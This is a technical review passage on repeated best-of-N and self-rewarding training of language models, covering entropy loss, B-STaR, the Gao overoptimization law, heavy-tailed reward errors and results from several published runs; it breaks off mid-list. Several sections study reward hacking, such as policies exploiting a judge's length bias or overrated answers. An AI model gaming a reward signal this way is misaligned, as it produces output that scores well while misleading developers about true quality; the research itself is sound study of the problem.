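RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy also fell much faster. Around iteration 100 its progress slowed noticeably, and GRPO later overtook it. The table shows each method's best average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

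| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

GRPO's final lead over RAFT++ was only 0.2 points on the larger model and 0.8 on the smaller one. The loss of entropy changed the shape of the learning curve more than the final score.

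Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to lost exploration and argue that wrong answers help preserve it. But training on wrong answers does not always help. Reinforce, a simple reinforcement learning method that trains on both correct and wrong answers, did worse than RAFT++ on both models. Reinforce-Rej, which skips problems whose sampled solutions are all correct or all wrong, did best. On the smaller model, most of its improvement over Reinforce came from skipping the problems with only wrong solutions.

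A further experiment with RAFT++ comes closer to testing whether entropy was the cause. It set the lower limit on s at 0.8 and raised the upper one to 1.28. Under an upper limit of 1.2, a word with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% before the loss stops rewarding the increase, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. A higher limit lets rare words gain more probability. On the LLaMA model, entropy stayed more stable, and late in training the modified version did better than the original. This supports the entropy explanation, although the change also allows larger updates in general.

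*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports part of this account. It traces the fall in entropy mainly to words in answers that score above average, the only kind RAFT++ trains on. It also reports that accuracy can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that entropy is an unreliable guide to accuracy on most benchmarks. Low entropy alone is therefore weak evidence that a run has finished.

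A more direct test is pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that during its self-improvement runs, pass@K rose for small K but fell slightly for large K. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but lost some of its rarer successes.

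### Nine rounds of B-STaR

*B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed measurements of this process. To find out why self-improvement usually stalled after three to five rounds, the researchers trained Mistral-7B for nine rounds using 11,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions per problem and then trained for 500 steps on those that passed a filter. This differs slightly from best-of-N training because a problem could contribute several solutions.

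The first of the two filters kept every solution with the correct final answer. The second added a score from a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution, and used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. A wrong solution could pass this second filter if its steps scored well enough. Only the first filter separates the effect of lost variety from the effect of reward model errors, as does the answer checking used by Xiong and colleagues. Checking answers can still let through solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

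Zeng and colleagues tracked three quantities besides ordinary accuracy:

- **Pass@K-S** is the share of problems with at least S different correct solutions among K samples. It is less sensitive to a single lucky success than pass@K.
- **Reward@K-S** is the share of problems for which the S highest-scoring solutions out of K are all correct. It measures how well the reward picks out good training data.
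- **Distinct equations** is the proportion of unique equations among all the correct solutions.

Accuracy rose well above that of ordinary fine-tuning, but the gains shrank each round. With answer checking alone, the proportion of distinct equations fell sharply. The process reward model prevented most of that decline, perhaps because it scored well-reasoned solutions above those that only reached the right answer. Pass@K-S rose at first and then fell, while Reward@K-S kept improving on MATH. Selection by reward was therefore still working well, which suggests that the shrinking variety of solutions was the bottleneck.

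In a separate comparison with 64 training samples per problem instead of 32, repeated training with answer checking alone raised accuracy on a single attempt at MATH from 17.0% to 23.0%. Pass@32 fell from 60.8% to 57.2%, a loss of 18 problems on a test of 500. This drop is small, and on APPS, a set of programming problems, pass@32 rose from 43.5% to 45.8%.

### Adjusting the temperature and the filter

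The remedy that Zeng and colleagues propose, also called B-STaR, chooses a new temperature and filter threshold before each round. For one problem, let n be the number of solutions that pass the filter and n′ the number of different correct ones among them. The balance score is

min(n′ / n*, 1) × n′ / n

where n* is the number of correct solutions the developer wants per problem. The first factor rewards having enough correct solutions, and the second rewards keeping wrong ones out.

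In their mathematics runs, n* is 6. Two selected solutions, both correct, would score 0.33 because they provide too little data. Selecting all 64 samples when only 16 are correct would score 0.25 because most of the data is wrong. Eight selected solutions, seven of them correct and distinct, would score 0.88.

Before each round, B-STaR tries many combinations of temperature and threshold on 600 training problems and uses the one with the highest average score. The chosen temperature started at 0.5, when the model needed careful sampling to get enough correct solutions. It reached 1.1 by the fifth round and mostly stayed there. The threshold dropped once, from 0 to −0.1. This is how the final accuracy compares, in percent, with the same kind of training at fixed settings:

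| Benchmark | Fixed settings | B-STaR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| APPS (programming) | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 71.2 | 73.0 |

Pass@32 on MATH also rose, from 62.6% to 67.2%. Changing only the temperature gave 25.0% accuracy on MATH and changing only the threshold gave 24.6%, so much of the gain there came from adjusting both. The order of the settings also mattered, since training with B-STaR's final temperature and threshold from the first round gave only 18.2%, worse than the default. None of the other fixed combinations tried matched B-STaR either.

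The programming and science results test exploration more cleanly, because the reward came from unit tests or known answers instead of a reward model, and B-STaR adjusted only the temperature. The gains were about two points, and some of that may come from a better average temperature instead of the round-by-round adjustment, since the search over fixed settings covered only mathematics.

B-STaR delayed the plateau but may not have removed it. Its accuracy was still rising after the fixed-setting runs had stalled, but its balance score had almost stopped improving, going from 0.678 in the eighth round to 0.679 in the ninth. Its advantage was also smaller with a stronger starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it beat the best of the other self-training methods by 0.8 to 1.4 points on the four benchmarks.

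## How errors in a fixed reward model cap true quality

Imperfect fine-tuning and lost variety limit how far the proxy reward can rise. The reward model's errors further limit true quality, because an answer can score highly by being good or by being overrated. Best-of-N selection favors both kinds of answer, and overrated answers can make up a growing share of the winners as training continues.

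### Why selection favors overrated answers

An answer's proxy reward is its true quality plus an error. The error may average zero over all the policy's answers, but it is usually positive among winning answers, because a positive error makes an answer more likely to win. In the bread example, the answer that blamed dry air won with a score of 1.6, although people rated it only 4 out of 10.

Gao and colleagues give a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed:

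expected quality = average quality + s × (proxy reward − average proxy reward), where s = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, s is one half. A winner that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point above average in true quality, and the other point is error. Such a reward model would still rank 75% of random pairs correctly, which is about how often RAFT's reward model agreed with its annotators.

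Errors of this kind slow progress but can't reverse it, because each extra point of proxy reward still raises quality by half a point. Quality can fall only if the reward model is less accurate on the answers it scores highest than on ordinary answers.

A fixed reward model can cap true quality by badly overrating just a few answers. Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's answers to a prompt are bad but outscore all the others. Under exact distillation, their share grows just as that of rare correct answers does, reaching 98% after four rounds with N = 8. Checking the reward model on 1,000 answers from the starting policy would turn up about one of these bad answers.

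Reward models are also likely to be least reliable on the answers that later rounds produce, because developers usually train them on comparisons between answers from an early policy. A set of 90,000 such comparisons contains 180,000 answers. After three perfect rounds with N = 8, half of the new policy's answers would rank in the top 0.14% of the starting policy's output. Only about 240 of the training answers, spread over all the prompts, would rank that high. After a fourth round, the equivalent number is about 30, so the reward model is mostly extrapolating.

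Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favor length and keeps favoring it after extra length stops helping. They expect that this kind of failure, which they call extremal Goodhart, caused most of the decline in their experiments.

### The gold-reward experiment and its law

The main experiments used a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold reward model labeled pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better, so the labels contained no random noise. For each n, the experimenters picked the answer with the highest proxy reward out of n samples and recorded its gold reward. They normalized gold rewards so that the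 starting policy had an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

The results fit a simple law:

gold gain = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The coefficient α gives the initial slope, and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the gains. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at the peak.)

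Gao and colleagues found this formula by trial and error, using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). It then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). With N = 8 and exact distillation, that range would cover just over five rounds.

The law describes averages over many prompts, and individual prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winning answer with n = 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, the winner was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, the winner was a description of a pothole. Its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold reward model also makes mistakes.

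The coefficients depended on the reward model:

- **Size.** Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward held up better under strong selection.
- **Data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating data did not help. The validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different ones. Guessing gives 0.693.

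Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### What the law predicts for repeated rounds

Suppose N = 8, with illustrative coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2. The KL divergence comes from the formula for continuous rewards, with n = 8^t after t rounds.

| Round | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold gain |
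|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 5.24 | 2.29 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 7.32 | 2.71 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 9.40 | 3.07 | 1.19 |

The first round brings more than two thirds of the maximum gain of 1.25. True quality is flat between rounds 3 and 4, then falls. The proxy reward does not reflect this, since in the experiments it rose roughly in line with d, which grows by 18% in the fourth round.

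The peak is at 6.25 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Training would reach it just after the second round with N = 32, and between the tenth and eleventh rounds with N = 2.

Applying the law to repeated rounds assumes exact distillation, and Gao and colleagues did not test the law on a policy fine-tuned this way. RAFT's final policies scored lower on the proxy reward than one round of exact distillation would. If the law held for them, they would still be well short of the peak, and their plateau would come from the training process, not from reward model errors.

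Measuring the trained policy's KL divergence would not show where the policy is on the curve, because fine-tuning can change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and its gold reward followed a different law, d(α − β log d). The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

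### How much quality a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows like

√min(log M, K)

Once K is well above log M, moving the policy further from its starting point can't raise this ceiling.

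Their model has a large pool of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer in the pool is a suitable reply to a given prompt with probability p. They prove that any method that learns from M comparisons and stays within the budget satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof bounds the gain in two ways.

- **By the KL budget.** A policy that ignores the rewards earns the average gold reward. For any t > 0, a policy within K nats of it can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes this bound as small as possible, which gives σ√(2K).
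- **By the data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about the rest, so the expected reward of any other answer is just the average. About 2pM of the compared answers suit a new prompt. No method can beat the best of those on average, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

They also show that a well-chosen dataset can come close to this limit. The dataset compares every pair among about √(2M) answers once, which ranks them completely. Choosing the highest-ranked suitable answer, as far as the KL budget allows, then achieves a gain proportional to √min(K, log(p√(2M))). When M and K are large, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2.

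The theorem limits the best possible gain but does not predict a decline. The proxy reward in its construction equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimizing it further never lowers the expected gold reward. Optimizing a trained reward model can lower it, because trained models also give confident scores to answers unlike any in their training data.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold gain for each proxy.

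For the smallest proxy, the formula a + b√log M, with fitted constants a and b, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Formulas with √M or M in place of √log M explained 80.3% and 57.1%, respectively. The √log M formula also explained 98.9% for the 1.7-billion proxy and 97.2% for the 4-billion one. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained 95% to 96%.

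The evidence for slow growth is strong, but it is weaker for the exact formula. Using log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two formulas. Over this range √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, so the two curves have almost the same shape. The dataset grew from 2 to 1,000 prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts. The experiment also selected among existing answers without training a policy.

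Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K close to log(pM). Under exact distillation, t rounds use about t log N − 1 nats, so the useful number of rounds would be roughly

t ≈ (1 + log(pM)) / log N

The table shows the result for 100,000 comparisons and N = 8. The last column uses log(p√(2M)) from the lower bound instead.

| Prompt overlap p | Rounds, using log(pM) | Rounds, using log(p√(2M)) |
|---|---|---|
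| 1 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

These numbers are consistent with runs often stalling within a few rounds, but they are not a forecast, because p for a real dataset and the constants that link the formula to a real reward model are unknown. The dependence on M is more informative. With N = 8, one more useful round requires 8 times as many comparisons by the first estimate and 64 times as many by the second.

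### When quality levels off and when it collapses

Whether strong selection eventually lowers quality depends on the answers with the very highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, label each answer by u, the fraction of the policy's answers that it outscores. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. The average quality of the best of n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, integrated from 0 to 1

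They prove that V can turn downward as n grows only if Q does. Setting n = N^t extends this result to t rounds of best-of-N under exact distillation.

The shape of Q near the top depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose 20% of answers are correct and correct answers score 1 point higher on average. The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is correct under three error distributions. Large errors are rarest under the normal distribution and most common under Student's t.

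| Score | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Laplace error (scale 1) | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 40% | 42% |
| 5 | 96% | 40% | 35% |
| 10 | ~100% | 40% | 27% |
| 100 | ~100% | 40% | 21% |

To reach the same score, a wrong answer needs an error 1 point larger than a correct answer does. Under the normal distribution, that extra point becomes less likely as the score rises, so very high scores are strong evidence of correctness. Under the Laplace distribution, the extra point always reduces the probability density by the same factor, so accuracy levels off at 40%. Under Student's t, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a very high score is almost no evidence of correctness and accuracy falls back toward 20%.

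Gui and colleagues prove the general version for cases where true quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of true quality. In simulations up to n = 512, which corresponds to three rounds with N = 8, quality declined whenever the errors followed a t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, but by the theorem it must eventually fall, so a rise in early rounds doesn't guarantee that later rounds will also improve quality.

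*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are relatively common. With such errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying extremely close to the starting policy and gaining almost no true quality. But in the paper's test of an open reward model on 16,000 answers from a chat model, the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests but does not prove that the errors were not heavy-tailed either.

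Normal errors that are independent of quality should not cause a decline, yet Gao and colleagues observed one. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. Gui and colleagues later proved that if the errors are normal but their spread varies with true quality, very strong selection ends up choosing answers at the quality level where the spread is largest. If the spread is largest for bad answers, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random as n grows. In one simulated case where quality declined, the reward model still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

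A model by Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, gives a rough estimate of when the decline begins. The scores of correct and incorrect answers follow two normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at about

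n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.5, n* is about 7, so the turning point comes within the first round of best-of-8. At 1.25, n* is about 3,000, and the turning point comes after just under four rounds. At 1.1, it comes after 24 rounds. A developer would have to know both standard deviations very precisely to predict the turning point from this formula.

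*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible curves for true reward: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the model of Yano and colleagues, the curve's early direction depends on whether correct answers usually outscore incorrect ones, and its later direction depends on which group has more extreme high scores.

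Collapse seems uncommon at moderate n. Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, accuracy never showed a statistically clear decline. When they saw only the answer, accuracy with one of them peaked at n = 4 on the harder benchmark and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. In a wider test with 32 answers per prompt, failures were rare and all involved code generation. But 256 answers correspond to only 2.7 perfect rounds with N = 8, and 32 answers to 1.7, so a longer run could go well beyond these tests.

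### Guarantees for selection with an imperfect reward

Worst-case theory gives limits that hold for any distribution of errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure regret, which is how far the average true quality of the chosen answers falls short of a good comparison policy's. Let quality range from 0 to 1, and let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's answers. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, they prove that once n is large enough

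regret ≤ C/n + √n · ε

C is larger when the starting policy rarely produces the comparison policy's answers. The C/n term shrinks because more samples make it easier to find a good answer. The error term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times more likely, so the mean squared error can also grow up to n-fold. In the worst cases, regret grows at this rate. Each round with N = 8 multiplies the error term by about 2.8. If ε is 0.02, the term reaches 0.45 after three rounds and 1.28 after four, which exceeds the whole quality scale.

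*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure of error, the largest error on any answer instead of the average, and its bound for best-of-N stays finite as N grows. Limiting the largest error rules out a huge error on a very rare answer, which can occur even when the average is small.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, replace average quality with the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats one from the starting policy. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misjudges a random pair. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N is optimal by this standard up to a logarithmic factor, but too large an N can still reduce the win rate. The error term in their bound is roughly N times the misjudgment rate. A reward model that agrees with people only as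 often as RAFT's did misjudges about 25% of pairs, so at N = 8 the error term is above 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

Several selection rules limit the damage from a large N.

- **Soft best-of-N** is the softer rule that Ferbach and colleagues studied, with every score multiplied by an adjustable factor. In the experiments of Aminian and colleagues, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N with a weak reward model, and the soft version reduced the damage.
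- **InferenceTimePessimism**, from Huang and colleagues, sets a threshold and picks answers above it with probability proportional to how far they exceed it. Its regret bound does not grow with N. In the bread example, with a moderate setting (β = 0.5 in their notation), it would pick the dry-air answer 50% of the time, the best answer 35% and the one-sentence answer 15%. The average human rating would be 6.2, compared with 4 for best-of-4.
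- **Top-fraction sampling**, from Sriraman and Block, picks at random from the top 1/m of the samples. The error term then depends on m and no longer on N.

*From Curiosity to Caution* also takes a pessimistic approach, with a single reward model and no retraining. It targets reward models whose errors are milder than the worst case.

The proofs for these rules cover one selection from a fixed policy, and repeated training can undo the protection. Suppose each round trains on random answers from the top eighth. Under exact distillation, the second round keeps the top eighth of that top eighth, and after three rounds only the top 1/512 of the starting policy's answers remain. Soft selection has the same problem, since Ferbach and colleagues show that repeating it still converges to the highest proxy reward when the highest score is finite.

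A guarantee that holds over many rounds requires a limit on the policy's distance from the starting policy, not just from the latest one. Mixing in reference data provides this limit. In the earlier example with 14 reference answers for every selected one, no answer becomes more than twice as likely as it was at the start, so the reward model's mean squared error can at most double. This limit on how likely answers can become also limits the possible gain in quality.

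## Reward and benchmark scores in published runs

Few published runs include a score for every round, and even fewer include both a reward curve and a benchmark curve. The runs in the table below come closest. None is plain best-of-N training, but all repeat the cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning.

In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on correct solutions that the models themselves had written to mathematics and programming problems. In *ImProver 2* (2026), Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite formal proofs. In both cases a program computed the reward.

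Two sets of runs used direct preference optimization (DPO) or a closely related method. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced SPPO, which gets its preferences from a fixed outside model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead had the policy judge its own answers in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*.

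N is the number of answers sampled per prompt. Where a benchmark curve has arrows, the first number is the score before training.

| Run | N | Rounds | Fixed reward? | Reward curve | Benchmark curve | Benchmark peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, PaLM 2-L, MATH | 32 | 3 | Yes | Still rising | 41% in round 2, 41.9% in round 3 | Round 3 or later |
| Singh and colleagues, PaLM 2-S*, APPS | 64 | At least 2 | Yes | Still rising | Fell in round 2 | Round 1 |
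| Ahuja and colleagues, shorter proofs | 16 (at test) | 4 | Yes | Same metric as benchmark | 0.236 → 0.265 → 0.318 → 0.330 → 0.299 | Round 3 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, more modular proofs | 16 (at test) | 4 | Yes | Same metric as benchmark | 0.007 → 0.062 → 0.134 → 0.143 → 0.096 | Round 3 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, fewer dependencies | 16 (at test) | 3 | Yes | Same metric as benchmark | 0.056 → 0.137 → 0.206 → 0.165 | Round 2 |
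| SPPO, Mistral-7B | Several | 3 | Yes | Still rising | Fell after round 1 or 2 | Round 1 or 2 |
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 16 | 3 | No | Not comparable between rounds | 12.69 → 19.03 → 20.71 → 14.02 | Round 2 |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 16 | 3 | No | Not comparable between rounds | 18.20 → 25.08 → 27.55 → 20.61 | Round 2 |

### Plateaus without a learned reward model

Singh and colleagues used 7,500 training problems from MATH and 2,342 from APPS. A program compared final answers to the MATH problems with the known ones and ran unit tests on the APPS code. Each round trained on up to ten correct solutions per problem, which kept easy problems from dominating the training set.

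Accuracy on the training problems rose roughly linearly with the number of rounds, but test accuracy on MATH improved only slightly after the first round. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy, and further rounds also hurt performance on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark.

The last gain on MATH, 0.9 points, is hard to distinguish from noise. With 5,000 test problems, a score of 41.9% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and fine-tuning adds further variation. In a related experiment, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly lower accuracy than training on 2,000. Singh and colleagues suspected that variation between runs caused the drop, but they lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

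Repeating the cycle seemed to help on MATH, though. PaLM 2-L scored 40.3% after one round of training on three times as many solutions from the base model, and 41.9% after three ordinary rounds. Both approaches sample 96 solutions per problem in total, so the difference comes from sampling some of them from an improved policy.

The APPS curves look like overoptimization, although there was no learned reward model to exploit. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to a small set of training problems, which would explain why APPS, with less than a third as many problems as MATH, did worse. Faulty programs that happened to pass the unit tests may also have contributed.

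A loss of variety in the model's samples is a less likely cause. After training, PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@K than the base model at every K tested, although the advantage was usually largest at K = 1. Restarting from the base model in every round may have helped preserve other skills. When PaLM 2-S* continued from its latest checkpoint instead, it did about as well on APPS but much worse on HumanEval.

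Ahuja and colleagues worked with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They trained a separate policy for each of three goals: fewer steps, fewer named lemmas from the library, and more independent subproofs. Each policy trained on pairs of better and worse rewrites, including samples from earlier rounds. Training stopped when the score on validation problems fell, rather than after a planned number of rounds.

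The score for shorter proofs, the average number of steps saved, rose by 0.029, 0.053 and 0.012 in the first three rounds and then fell by 0.031. Ahuja and colleagues call this saturation. They think the policy had learned the most common ways to improve a proof, and later rounds produced few new ones. They reused older samples to allow steady improvement over many rounds, but this did not prevent the decline.

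The decline took different forms. In the fourth round of training for modularity, the share of theorems with an improved proof fell from 11.8% to 6.5%. For length, that share rose slightly, from 12.1% to 13.1%, so the typical saving per shortened proof must have shrunk. Training for fewer dependencies also reduced the share of rewrites that passed Lean's checks, from 75.4% before training to 36.8% after the third round.

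All these scores are based on the best of 16 rewrites per theorem, so less variety among the rewrites could lower the scores even if the average rewrite stayed just as good.

### A fixed judge that kept seeing progress

SPPO's judge was PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters that compares two answers to the same prompt. In PairRM's comparisons, each new version of the policy beat the previous one, as it did with two competing methods, DPO and IPO. But benchmark performance declined after the first or second round with all three methods.

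One cause of the decline may be PairRM's bias toward long answers. PairRM ranked IPO above SPPO in the last round, and *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* attributes this to IPO exploiting that bias. Training may also have weakened skills that PairRM does not measure.

### When the policy judges its own answers

Chen and colleagues used a reward that comes as a by-product of DPO. After each round, they scored an answer y to prompt x by

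r(x, y) = β log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))

where π_new is the latest policy, π_old is the one before it, and β is a positive constant. An answer gets a high score if the last round of training made it more likely. Since both policies change every round, rewards from different rounds are not on the same scale.

For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. Without a correction, the winners averaged 1,031 characters longer than the losers, so they subtracted a length penalty. They also mixed in pairs from the original preference data, which made up half of the training set for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama-3.

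The scores in the table are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with reference answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote, then corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. In the third round, Zephyr's score fell by 6.7 points and Llama-3's by 6.9, erasing most of their earlier gains. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is at most about 1.8 points, so noise is unlikely to explain these drops.

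Chen and colleagues tuned their settings on AlpacaEval 2, so it was not fully held out. But the gains in the first two rounds also appeared on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, where Llama-3's score rose from 22.32 to 33.52 and then 39.13.

Chen and colleagues suggest that their fixed prompt set caused the drop. Each round trained on 9,600 pairs from a pool of about 10,000 prompts, so the third round mostly reused prompts the model had already trained on. They hypothesize that new prompts in each round would reduce the drop. This explanation is unconfirmed, but it is consistent with the overfitting that Singh and colleagues suspected on APPS.

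The judge may also have become less reliable. On 500 pairs of first-round answers, it agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for a separately trained reward model. The test did not cover third-round answers, and both the policy and the judge had changed by then.

Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler form of self-judging, in which they prompted the policy to grade its own answers from 0 to 5, but the gains did not last any longer. Zephyr's win rate peaked at 15.36 after one round, and Llama-3's peaked at 21.80 after two. By the third round, Llama-3's win rate had fallen to 16.86, below its starting score.

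Chen and colleagues describe such declines as a known problem and say that self-rewarding models and SPPO also improved only up to three iterations. Neither comparison shows that improvement must stop after three iterations. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a 70-billion-parameter model graded its own answers, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose in every iteration and was still rising when the run ended. The first iteration was supervised training on seed data, so only the later ones used self-generated rewards.

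*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, treats SPPO's judge as an input to the algorithm, separate from the policy, so SPPO is not a self-judging method. SPPO's benchmark scores began to decline after one or two rounds, so a claim of three successful iterations must refer to a different score. If SPPO used new prompts in each round, as Chen and colleagues suggest other methods did, new prompts were not enough to prevent the decline.

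Later experiments give little evidence that a changing judge is better in itself. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the length-controlled win rate of a self-rewarding Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 2.99 to 3.93 after the first round, then fell to 2.74 after the second. The differences are small, but the early peak is similar to Zephyr's. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that a fixed external reward model did better than two ordinary self-rewarding methods, but worse than a third method that made the policy's internal judges agree with each other.

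A theoretical result can make self-rewarding look more dependable than it is. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove under certain assumptions that the influence of a poor starting policy shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives an answer. With a KL penalty, the ideal update is then

π_(t+1)(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1+β)

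Here β controls how far the policy may move. If β is 1, each round squares every probability and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose a policy gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The more common answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The policy becomes more consistent, but its accuracy improves only if the more common answer is correct.

### Llama 2: new reward models and forgotten skills

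Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. After supervised training, it used only best-of-N fine-tuning up to the fourth version and later added reinforcement learning. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the samples, and the smaller models trained on its highest-scoring answers.

Each version of Llama 2 used the best reward models available at the time, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta updated them as new batches of human comparisons arrived, to keep them accurate on the latest policy's answers. Because the reward changed, Llama 2's progress doesn't show how long gains last with a fixed reward.

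Meta estimated how much another round could gain by comparing the maximum and median reward among up to 100 answers to each training prompt. The gap between the two grew with the number of answers.

The sampling temperature also affected headroom, and the best temperature changed during training. For a version already trained this way, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples. Meta concluded that developers should readjust the temperature as the policy changes. B-STaR later automated this kind of adjustment.

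At first, each version trained only on samples from the version just before it. Overall quality improved, but some skills got worse. The third version, for instance, was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines of poetry. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data and reported considerable improvement, but gave only qualitative evidence and no score for the gain.

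This kind of forgetting could easily go unnoticed in an average reward. By the third version, Meta's reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT more than half the time for both helpfulness and safety. GPT-4's judgments were less favorable, but the final version's win rate was still above 60%. In a separate human evaluation of helpfulness, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%.

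### One more cycle in Keye-VL-1.5

A more recent example is Keye-VL-1.5, a vision-language model that the video company Kwai released in September 2025. Its training used best-of-N selection between two stages of reinforcement learning:

1. After the first stage, the policy wrote new answers to questions from its earlier supervised training set.
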